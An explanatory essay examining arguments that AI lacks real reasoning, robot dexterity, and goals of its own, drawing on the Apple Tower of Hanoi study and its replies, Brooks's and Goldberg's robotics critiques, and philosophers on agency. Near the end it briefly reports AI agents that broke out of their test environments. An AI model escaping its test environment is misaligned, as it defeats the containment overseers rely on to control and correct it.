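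Mitchell and Martha Lewis tried a test of this sort in 2024, with questions such as what *ijkl* should change to if *abcd* changes to *abce*. People and OpenAI's GPT models could both answer these. When the questions gave a shuffled alphabet to use instead, people still did well but the models did much worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models are bad at, and that GPT-4 could solve the problems when allowed to write and run code. A change that looks superficial to a person may make the problem harder for a machine.

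### Three different claims

Someone who says that AI only recognises patterns may mean any of three things. One is *memorisation*, the claim that models store their training data and repeat it. This is the easiest of the three to refute. Quanta's interviewer, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, brings up the unit distance problem, an old question from Paul Erdős that an AI model recently solved by joining two parts of mathematics in a new way. The model couldn't have memorised the solution, because nobody had solved the problem before. Mitchell calls the result creative, though it reminds her of EURISKO, an early program that produced hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas and left people to find the few good ones. She wants to know how many wrong approaches the new model tried, and how it recognised the right one.

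Another claim is that the models solve new problems only when these are close to their training data. In 2023, for example, Thomas McCoy and colleagues at Princeton asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted by a fixed number of places. It decoded 51 per cent of messages when the original text was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words, although the decoding rule was the same.

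The claim that models can solve only problems near their training data is hard to test in general. Outsiders don't know what is in that data, and Mitchell says that models trained on nearly everything "don't have to transfer anything". A critic can also make the claim unfalsifiable by deciding afterwards that every problem the model solved was near its training data and every problem it failed was far from it. To make the claim testable, critics have to specify in advance which problems count as distant.

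The last claim is *alien method*, that the models do generalise but by a process unlike human thought. Mitchell leans towards this claim when she calls AI an alien kind of intelligence. If it is true, the models could still be thinking, but people who rely on them couldn't use their experience of other people to predict where the models will fail. Marcus's copying network is an argument for short reach, and neither his argument nor Mitchell's depends on memorisation being true.

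### What Apple tested

The best-known dispute over these claims began in June 2025, when six researchers at Apple published a study of *reasoning models*, which are language models that developers have trained to write out long working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, distrusted the usual mathematics tests, because the questions may have leaked into the training data. On a contest for American school pupils, for instance, the models did worse on the 2025 questions than on those of 2024, while people did better. The team therefore used four puzzles that it could make harder one notch at a time:

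- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
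- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models and used less text. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, solved the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks in 18 per cent of attempts, and its accuracy collapsed at nine disks.

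Two further results seemed more damaging than the collapse. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, it began to write out less of its working, although it had plenty of room for more. And when the researchers gave the model the method for solving the puzzle, so that it only had to follow the steps, it still failed at about the same size.

The models' performance was also uneven across puzzles. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. This explanation is the short-reach claim, and it is plausible, but they couldn't inspect the training data to check it.

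### How long the answer becomes

With three disks on peg A and the goal on peg C, the solution has seven moves: disk 1 to C, disk 2 to B, disk 1 to B, disk 3 to C, disk 1 to A, disk 2 to C, disk 1 to C. The same idea works for any number. To move *n* disks, move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the *n* − 1 back on top of it. If *M(n)* is the number of moves,

*M(n)* = 2*M(n* − 1) + 1, with *M*(1) = 1

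which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer without making the idea any harder.

The table below uses an estimate of ten tokens per move. The last column is based on a hypothetical solver that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent errors, any one of which makes the whole answer wrong.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of a perfect list |
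|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically none |

Apple's team allowed most of the models 64,000 tokens, which is too few to write out the answer for 13 disks, even for a model that understood the puzzle perfectly. A solver that makes one mistake per thousand moves will also usually fail at ten disks. A low score on a large puzzle could therefore come from too few tokens, occasional mistakes or a failure to reason, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

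### The replies

The estimate of ten tokens per move comes from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that appeared within days. Lawsen says that Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, wrote most of it. Its most damaging point is that Apple's team tested River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and gave the models zero for not solving them. The Apple researchers later dropped these cases, but they point out that most models were already failing at three pairs, which is solvable.

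Lawsen also argues that models stop early on purpose. One wrote that the pattern continues but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This would explain some failures, but not the main ones. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, far below the token limit. A model that reached the limit or chose to stop would also leave a list that was correct but unfinished. Shojaee and colleagues report that the lists instead contained illegal moves, the first at around move 40 of the 255 for eight disks.

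A model's wrong answer can be far from the correct one. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints the answer of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which needs 127 moves. The first 22 moves were fine. At move 23 the model put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3, which the rules forbid. At move 63, the number of moves needed for six disks, its answer stated that every disk had arrived.

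Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all of the programs were correct, though there were few trials. A sensible person would also write a program rather than list all 32,767 moves. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, and textbooks print the solution. A student who had memorised it would also pass, so the test can't distinguish understanding from recall.

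### What happened when others reran the puzzles

Later experiments removed the faults one at a time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossings. It solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had little trouble with small puzzles that use a boat for two, the kind that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed to solve. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work, so size alone evidently did not make a puzzle hard.

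The results for the Tower of Hanoi were different. The team asked for only a few moves at a time, each request continuing from the last, so that the length of the answer could not explain a failure. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving the same disks back and forth in legal moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which used at most eight disks to avoid the token limit, reports a similar limit of roughly seven or eight for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1. All of these models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the current limit is an open question.

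There is a better explanation of the collapse than either side gave at first. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that it comes from small errors in *attention*, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token counts towards the next one. In a long list of similar tokens, a little weight goes to the wrong places. The errors add up, and once they pass a threshold the model produces a wrong token. In a simple case of their formula, the accuracy *a* on a task of length *c* is

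*a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *r* is a small noise rate. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at 100 and 22 per cent at 200. A graph of this looks like a sudden collapse, although the solver works in exactly the same way throughout.

Raju and Netrapalli tested whether noise inside the network could explain the collapse. They shuffled the labels on ten disks, which can be labelled in more than 3.6 million ways, so a memorised list would be useless. The prompt included a rule that gives the disk to move at each step, so the models had nothing to figure out. Two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1 were accurate on short stretches, and their accuracy then fell along the predicted curve. Apple's team had argued that randomness wasn't to blame, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they turned off the random choice between likely tokens. But that removes only the randomness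 in choosing a token, and the noise Raju and Netrapalli describe arises before that step.

A formula with two adjustable numbers will fit many falling curves, so the good fit doesn't prove the mechanism. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in ordinary addition didn't fit the curve at all. They were erratic, perhaps because the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, but they followed the curve once the question prescribed a method. A person who has learned to add in columns uses the same method for five digits as for fifty, so the erratic errors are some evidence for the claim that the models use alien methods. Netrapalli also works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models.

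If the trouble is accumulated error, correcting errors at every step should cure it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with a Tower of Hanoi of more than a million moves. Each call to a language model saw only the current position and chose one move. The system repeated the question until one answer was *k* votes ahead. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is one tempting wrong answer, the vote goes the right way with probability

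*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

If *p*, the chance that a single vote is correct, is 99 per cent, requiring a lead of three votes for each move would give about one chance in three of a perfect million moves, and requiring a lead of four would give a 99 per cent chance. In practice, the system made no errors, and small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

Meyerson and colleagues decline to say what this result implies about whether a model thinks. The result shows that the models could do the individual steps. But people had divided the task into those steps, and dividing a task well is a large part of what we usually mean by thinking it through. Gemini's failures with short requests suggest that the division matters, since each request still covered several moves and no vote corrected them.

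### Familiar questions with a catch

The Tower of Hanoi mostly tests whether a model can complete many steps without a mistake. Short trick questions are closer to what Mitchell has in mind, because they leave little room for errors to build up. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports results on 149 puzzles that resemble well-known ones. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, solved 60 per cent of them, against 30 per cent for the older GPT-4o. Reasoning didn't help on every puzzle. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning solved 37 puzzles that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had missed, but missed 25 that the older model had solved.

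*BrainBench* (2026) sorts its trick questions by the kind of trap and covers newer models. Models averaged 40 per cent on questions that depend on an unstated physical limit, one of the two hardest kinds. GPT-4o mini got none right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 73 per cent. On questions that contain a false assumption, scores ran from 7 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 100 per cent for the best Claude models. Yet on questions about negation and exceptions, GPT-4o mini scored highest and GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning scored lowest. Newer models fall for fewer of these traps overall, which is hard to explain by memorisation alone, but their weaknesses are not the ones we would expect in a person.

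### Comparing judgements with people's

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest test so far of the alien-method claim. It collected 258 experiments on human common sense from 100 published papers and gave them to 50 language models. Topics include physical events, causes, blame and other people's beliefs. The score measures how closely a model's answers resemble people's, whether or not the model's answers are correct. It is *R*², the squared correlation between the model's average answers and the human averages. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly.

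| Kind of experiment | Best model | One half of the people against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models resembled people more, but they improved much more slowly here than on tests of mathematics and programming. Gemini 3.1 Pro was weakest in physical reasoning, scoring 0.33 with images and 0.24 with video. Even within a subject, the same model might match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another from the same paper.

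A low score could mean that the model is better than people. Wu and colleagues could check this in only 11 of the 258 experiments, those whose papers report accuracy. People got 79 per cent right and Gemini 73 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, and Gemini resembled people more in the experiments where it did relatively well. Wu and colleagues also repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new participants' averages matched the original ones at 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini, so unreliable human data explains only part of the gap.

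Memorisation of the papers doesn't seem to explain the scores either. Gemini could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but its results weren't significantly closer to the human data for papers it recognised more accurately.

The results support the view that models judge differently from people, especially about moving scenes, but they can't show that the models don't reason. Many of the questions, such as how much blame someone deserves, have no correct answer, and careful people from different cultures might disagree about them too. A model could also give the same answers as people for different reasons, as Clever Hans did. Evidence about how models reach their answers has to come partly from inside the models, where Mitchell hopes to find it.

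### What a failure can prove

People also do badly when a problem is presented differently, and this is not usually taken to mean that they don't think. In 1985 Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon rewrote a small Tower of Hanoi puzzle as stories about monsters holding globes. Some versions took people up to 16 times as long as others, although the logic was the same. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Only about one in ten choose correctly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most do when it is about who is old enough to drink beer.

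Failure on an altered problem doesn't show an absence of thought, but it can show how much a model relies on familiarity. If a model scores 90 per cent on familiar puzzles and 60 per cent on altered ones that are no harder, familiarity was responsible for about 30 points, and the other 60 still need an explanation. This estimate depends on the altered puzzles being no harder, as Webb's reply to Lewis and Mitchell makes clear, and that has to be true for the solver being tested.

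The kind of mistake a solver makes is better evidence of whether it is reasoning than the number of mistakes. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river one at a time. If the puzzle is changed so that the boat can hold all of them, a solver that still answers with the traditional seven crossings is repeating the famous solution. But if a solver gets 39 moves right in the Tower of Hanoi disk puzzle and the fortieth wrong, it has probably lost its place. Apple's team found mostly mistakes of this second kind, so their study is weaker evidence for Mitchell's and Marcus's argument than its title suggests.

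The study also had no human participants. Marcus, who called it a possible knockout blow in his newsletter, acknowledged that many people fail with eight disks too, but replied that we built computers to do long, tedious calculations without mistakes. That is a fair thing to expect of a tool, but failing at it doesn't show that a system isn't thinking, since people think and are bad at long calculations.

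## The argument that robots cannot learn skilled action this way

Skill with the hands, which roboticists call *dexterity*, is a separate problem from reasoning. Many companies are trying to solve it by recording people at work and training a neural network to reproduce the movements. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who wrote "Elephants Don't Play Chess", thinks the recordings leave out touch. LeCun thinks a robot needs far too many demonstrations before it can copy them reliably. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks collecting enough data will take a very long time.

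### How engineers prepared speech, pictures and text

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks criticised the makers of *humanoid robots*, machines shaped roughly like people. These companies promise that one such robot could take over any manual job without changes to the workplace. To do that, it would need hands as good as a person's. This standard is much higher than animal level, so a robot could fall short of it and still handle objects better than a cat.

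The companies' confidence owes a lot to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general learning methods with more computing power keep beating methods built on human knowledge. Brooks accepts that learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. But in each case, he says, people had already worked out how to prepare the signal:

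- Speech software samples a sound perhaps 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the result into overlapping pieces of about 25 milliseconds and measures the strength of each band of pitch. Much of this comes from telephone engineers, who needed to know how far they could compress a voice before listeners stopped understanding it.
- A camera delivers one long stream of numbers. Software arranges them in a grid, and a *convolutional network* looks for the same small patterns everywhere in it, so it recognises a cat in the corner as easily as one in the middle. Kunihiko Fukushima, who pioneered the design in the 1970s, took it from discoveries about the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.
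- A language model receives text as tokens and turns each into a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3). Writing is itself an old technology for storing language and sending it elsewhere.

People have never had a common way to record a touch, store it, send it to someone else and play it back, so engineers don't know which parts of the signal to keep.

The claim about preparation is weaker than it was in 2019. In 2020, Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which drops the convolutional design and cuts a picture into squares. It did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million pictures but better after training on 300 million. Some speech systems now learn from the raw sound wave too. With enough data, a network can evidently learn to do much of the preparation. This helps little with touch, for which there is hardly any data. Training also cannot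 recover a signal that nobody recorded, which is the stronger half of Brooks's argument.

### What a hand feels

Brooks shows two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, she tries the same task after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match and fumbles to turn it the right way round. The task takes her about four times as long, although she can see the match and still has feeling in the rest of her hand.

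The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with roughly 1,000 in each fingertip, according to a count that goes back to Johansson's work in the 1970s. They come in four types, which differ in how large an area they cover and how quickly they stop responding to steady pressure. David Ginty's laboratory at Harvard studies the wider touch system, in which researchers have found fifteen families of neurons. Nerve endings called Meissner corpuscles detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and force.

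Video captures almost none of this. A hand holding an egg safely looks much like one about to crush it. Yet Tesla now trains its Optimus robot on video from workers who wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras, according to a press report that Brooks quotes. Figure, another company that makes humanoid robots, has announced a similar plan.

Teleoperation also records the robot's own movements, but Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, finds it crude. The operator usually can't feel the forces at the robot's wrist, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and works to a precision of about one to three centimetres. This is good enough to fold towels, but Holson has proposed fifteen harder tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

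Brooks also thinks the robots learn the wrong kind of thing. Most training produces a *policy*, a rule that turns what the sensors read now into what the robot does next. He suspects that people instead follow a plan and adjust it by touch. Someone unlocking a door in the dark, for instance, slides the key around until it drops into the lock, then pushes, then turns. The same pressure on the fingertips calls for a different movement at each stage.

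The match videos are weaker evidence than the receptor counts. They show one person who had relied on touch all her life and had lost it minutes earlier, and she did eventually light the match. A reader of the essay mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and far from what factory work or nursing demands. His better reply was that he can reach into a bag without looking, recognise several objects by feel and pull out the one he wants, a task that no camera outside the bag could guide a robot through.

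He is less consistent about speed. He told one reader that humanoid companies are betting on human dexterity at human speed. He told another that speed was not his point, because current methods won't learn the tasks at all. The videos mainly support the claim about speed.

### What Brooks has changed since

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that he was confident, at least for the next ten years, that companies were collecting the wrong data and learning the wrong thing. He was less sure of his further argument that learning may be the wrong approach altogether, which he said "may not hold up". He also made an exception for suction grippers. A soft suction cup bends to fit whatever it touches, so the robot relies less on touch, and training on images alone might work.

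His summer posts do not change the argument about touch. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July, Brooks (2026) kept his dates for dexterous hands and complained of "humanoid theater", videos shot in homes that are really film sets, with wide, clear walkways and no people around. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August, Brooks (2026) estimated that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. If touch needs a new idea, the wait could be long even with plenty of money.

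### Replies about touch

Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* reports that the essay "kicked off a furor in the small world of robotics". Many of the researchers who disagree with it work at Google DeepMind or at Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that Karol Hausman, Sergey Levine, Chelsea Finn and others founded in 2024. These researchers have two answers to the argument about touch.

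One reply is that cameras can replace much of the sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's π0, a vision-language-action model from 2024, uses no touch sensors. It receives images from several cameras, including one on each wrist, and the angles of the robot's joints. A wrist camera can show a cloth bunching up between the fingers or a cup starting to tilt. The joint angles also give a little information about contact, since a gripper that stops before it has fully closed must be holding something. In 2024, Google DeepMind's two-armed ALOHA robots tied shoelaces and hung shirts on hangers using cameras and simple two-finger grippers. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence attempted tasks from Holson's list and published videos of its robots washing a greasy pan and using a key.

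These demonstrations suggest that fine work doesn't always need touch. They don't refute the bag example, where the contact is out of sight. Brooks could also point out that the engineers chose the objects and the lighting, and that a robot that ties one pair of laces may fail with another.

The other answer is to add touch sensors. GelSight, which Edward Adelson's group at MIT invented, is a soft pad with a camera behind it that photographs how the pad deforms. It turns touch into pictures, which engineers already know how to prepare, store and send. In 2017 Roberto Calandra, Levine and colleagues recorded more than 9,000 grasping attempts by a gripper fitted with these pads. Adding the touch images to ordinary camera images substantially improved the robot's grasping. Levine's own research therefore supports Brooks on the value of touch, but it also suggests that the missing tradition of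 working with touch data may be easier to build than Brooks implies.

Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that fixes a robot hand about ten centimetres from a person's gloved hand. The person's fingers move the robot's, which have touch sensors, and the person feels some of the resistance at the joints. Brooks calls it a step beyond visual data but says it still captures far less than a human hand senses.

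The disagreement of principle is narrow. If a task depends on contact that no camera can see, more video won't teach it. Both sides are guessing about the practical questions of how many useful jobs are like that and when good sensors will be cheap and tough enough for daily work.

### LeCun on copying demonstrations

LeCun's objection would apply even to robots with a perfect sense of touch. In *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zurich, LeCun (2026) said that self-driving car companies have millions of hours of driving data but still can't train a car to drive as reliably as people by having it imitate them. He said the robotaxis that do work are heavily engineered and carry extra sensors. According to a short profile published with the transcript, he calls vision-language-action models "doomed" because they need vast amounts of training data, but the profile is partly machine-generated and the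 wording may not be his.

Gamble explains that teleoperation gives the best data, but each hour of data occupies a robot and a skilled operator for an hour. What a robot learns also depends on its body, so a policy trained on one arm usually needs a lot of adjustment to work on another.

An old result in machine learning shows why copying is fragile. Suppose that a robot goes wrong at each step with a small probability ε, and that each error leaves it in a position no demonstration covered, from which it can't recover. An early error then spoils everything that follows. Over a task of *T* steps, the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly

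½ε*T*²

as long as ε*T* is small. With one error per thousand steps, a 100-step task loses about 5 steps on average and a 200-step task nearly 20. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University proved a limit of this kind in 2010. If the robot could recover immediately, the loss would be only ε*T*, or 0.1 and 0.2 steps. More demonstrations make ε smaller, but they don't remove the square unless some of them show how to recover.

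### Replies about demonstrations

The case for learning starts from the variety of the world. Hoffmann (2026), in a robotics lecture at the Czech Technical University in Prague, says the world is too messy for engineers to program robots one behaviour at a time. Learning from data is attractive because a robot can acquire broad knowledge first and then adapt to a new task, room or body with little further training. The teenager in LeCun's example learns to drive in about twenty hours partly because of sixteen years of earlier learning.

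Some of that broad knowledge can come from the web. Google DeepMind's RT-2, a 2023 model that Finn, Hausman and Levine worked on, trained on web pictures and text together with robot recordings. When someone asked for the extinct animal, it picked up a toy dinosaur, which no robot demonstration had taught it to do. But its developers acknowledged that the web data gave it no new movements. It could only apply a familiar grasp to an unfamiliar object. This limit matters a great deal for dexterity, where the movement is the difficult part.

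Recordings from other robots fill some of the gap. For π0.5, a 2025 model meant to tidy homes that were not in its training data, Physical Intelligence had only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing housework. That data made up 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training, and the rest came from other kinds of robot, the web and similar sources. Google DeepMind reported the same year that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 could do tasks on one robot that it had learned only from another. Gamble's point about bodies is therefore true of many systems, but it doesn't look like a fixed limit.

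Practice is the best answer to accumulating errors. In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed letting the learner act, asking an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and training it on those answers. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, from late 2025, extends the idea. People first demonstrate a task, then correct the robot as it works, and afterwards the robot learns from its own successes and failures. A second network estimates how close the robot is to finishing, so that training can favour actions that brought it closer. The company says this more than doubled the robot's output on some of the hardest tasks.

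Practice suits jobs like folding boxes and making coffee much better than it suits lifting a frail person out of bed. For that job, LeCun's requirement that a robot predict the results of its actions still applies.

LeCun and the robot-learning researchers disagree in principle about whether a robot can be reliable if it maps what it sees directly to what it does, but engineers are already mixing the two approaches. According to Gamble, the humanoid company 1X uses one model to predict a video of what should happen next and a second to convert that prediction into movements, while a company called Generalist combines ideas from world models and vision-language-action models.

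### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Goldberg (2025) makes a more modest claim than Brooks or LeCun. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, he accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots and asks only when. The Robot Report names Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among the people whose short timetables he disputes.

He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and pictures used to train a leading model. For the conversion he credits Kevin Black, a researcher at Physical Intelligence. The figure is easy to check for text alone. LeCun puts the training text at 20 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, with no breaks,

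20,000,000,000,000 ÷ 250 = 80 billion minutes ≈ 152,000 years

At eight hours a day, this is roughly LeCun's figure of 400,000 years. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data, which many robots and operators had collected in less than a year. At that rate, he says, collecting as much training data for a robot as ChatGPT had would take 100,000 years.

He doesn't expect anyone to wait that long, and the collection rate has already risen. The table gives the size of three collections in years of continuous recording.

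| Collection | Hours | Years | Goldberg's total is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0's training data | about 10,000 | 1.1 | about 88,000 times |
| Parcel robots at Ambi Robotics | 200,000 | 23 | about 4,400 times |
| People wearing sensors, for Generalist | about 500,000 | 57 | about 1,750 times |

The figure for Ambi, which Goldberg co-founded, comes from MIT LIDS's *MIT Robotics Seminar*, and the one for Generalist comes from Gamble. Neither company's data can simply replace varied robot data, because Ambi's robots only handle parcels and Generalist's recordings are of people. Still, the estimate depends almost entirely on how fast the amount of data grows. Starting from one year of robot data, the world would reach 100,000 years of it in about 17 years if the amount doubled annually, or in five if it grew tenfold annually.

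Hours are also an odd unit for comparing text with movement. Someone reading at 250 words a minute takes in about 25 bytes per second. A two-armed robot with 14 motors that receives 50 commands a second generates about 2,800 bytes per second, excluding video. Measured in bytes, the gap would be at least a hundred times smaller. However, most of those commands are nearly identical to the ones before, and similar redundancy weakened LeCun's comparison with the four-year-old.

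Goldberg doubts that simulation or online video will provide a shortcut. Simulation is good for training robots to fly, walk or do backflips, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that nobody can model accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't reliably recover the exact 3D positions of fingers from flat images. Even a perfect method for doing so would yield only about a third of his total.

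Levine largely agrees about the shortcuts. In his 2025 essay "Sporks of AGI", he compared simulation, human video and hand-held grippers to the spork, which is a poor spoon and a poor fork, and argued that they can supplement real robot data but not replace it. His colleagues later reported that human video became more useful to a model once it had trained on enough varied robot data. Supporters of robot learning also reply that robots don't have to close the whole data gap. A vision-language-action model already contains a language model trained on the web, so it needs robot data mainly for movement, though nobody knows how much it needs.

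Levine and Goldberg also agree that working robots should collect the data. Goldberg would deploy them sooner by combining learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning separate modules for tasks such as planning a path, which engineers can test and repair one at a time. The robots would start with one job, record everything and move on to similar jobs. Ambi's machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour and need a person to help. Levine and Goldberg disagree about timing, as Levine expects general models to make robots capable sooner. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he gave a median estimate of about five years for a robot that could run a household, while Brooks thinks the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

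### Who gains from each view

Nearly everyone in this debate has a financial stake in it. Brooks co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses, and says investors have asked him why he bothers when they expect humanoids to take most jobs within two years. Goldberg, who co-founded Ambi and Jacobi Robotics, advises starting with specialised robots, which is Ambi's business. LeCun has his own company, AMI Labs. On the other side, investors valued Physical Intelligence at $5.6 billion in November 2025, and Musk has said Optimus could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. Brooks notes in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that some start-ups in the field were worth billions before they had shipped a product.

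In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, in a story Brooks quotes at length, that leaders of several humanoid companies thought their own industry was overhyped. Their view deserves more weight because it goes against their interest. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, said his company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. Kaan Dogrusoz, a former Apple engineer who runs Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s, which was the right idea before the technology was ready.

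## The argument that AI has no goals of its own

Better touch sensors and more practice may one day let a robot do a full day's work without help. Some philosophers think it still wouldn't be acting independently, because it would be working towards its makers' and users' goals. This objection concerns the last of the three senses of independence, having goals of one's own, and it applies to software as much as to robots.

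Part of the disagreement is about the word "agent". Computer scientists apply it to almost any program that pursues a goal, while philosophers usually require more, and Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, describes a tension between the two uses. But even some admirers of language models accept the objection for now. In their book *The Emergent Mind*, Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland, a pioneer of neural networks, argue that human thought and the abilities of language models arise in much the same way, from many simple connected units. But they also write that current systems "generally lack goal systems of their own", according to Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026). Suri thinks engineers could add such systems later.

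### Running past a defender

"Do AI agents have minds?", a 2026 article that Information Age republished from The Conversation, gives a simple version of this argument. Its author appears to be Tom Cochrane, a philosopher based in Australia whose main subjects include the emotions, according to Flinders University's *Dr Tom Cochrane*.

Cochrane grants that an AI agent can come up with complicated and unexpected sub-goals while it carries out a task. He compares these to a footballer's aim of running past a defender. The run has a point only because the player wants to score, and scoring, which is just moving a ball over a line, has a point only because people are playing football. In the same way, an AI agent opens a file to look for a bug because someone asked for working software, and Cochrane says the sub-goal is meaningless without that request.

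For people, the chain ends in something they care about, such as satisfying their hunger, whereas for an AI agent it ends in a person's instruction. Cochrane therefore groups AI agents with thermostats, which regulate the temperature without having the goal of regulating it. From this he argues that AI agents have no minds, because he regards thinking about something as a task that a thinker performs for a goal.

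The football comparison shows that a sub-goal depends on a larger goal, but not whose goal the larger one is. A chef cooks what the customer orders and still acts for reasons of her own, such as wages or pride. Cochrane therefore needs a further premise, that an AI agent has nothing like wages or pride to act for, and he uses biology to support it. He says that mental activity in living things develops out of the processes that constantly rebuild the body and keep it alive, starting with simple signals about food and warmth, whereas an AI agent's information processing has no such connection to its hardware.

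He also concludes that people are responsible for whatever an AI agent does, since they are acting through it. That may be right, but their responsibility doesn't depend on whose goals the agent has. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even though the dog had its own reasons for biting.

Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* argues that a real agent can refuse a task because of its own values or interests, and that AI agents that broke out of their test environments were still pursuing assigned tasks. However, chatbots refuse requests every day because developers trained them to. Whether those refusals count depends on whether trained values can be a system's own, which is the question this criterion was meant to answer.

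### What a living thing has at stake

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, work out the biological argument in more detail. They set three conditions for being an autonomous agent:

- *Individuality*: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
- *Normativity*: because it could fall apart, some things are good for it and others bad, and it responds to the difference.
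- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the source of what it does. A nurse may do a lot for a patient's health, but the patient isn't acting.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas an algorithm gets both its target and its environment from someone else. He adds that engineers keep software separate from hardware so that a program can run on any suitable machine, while a cell has no such separation. Finally, he argues that organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are badly defined, while algorithms deal with problems that someone has already defined precisely.

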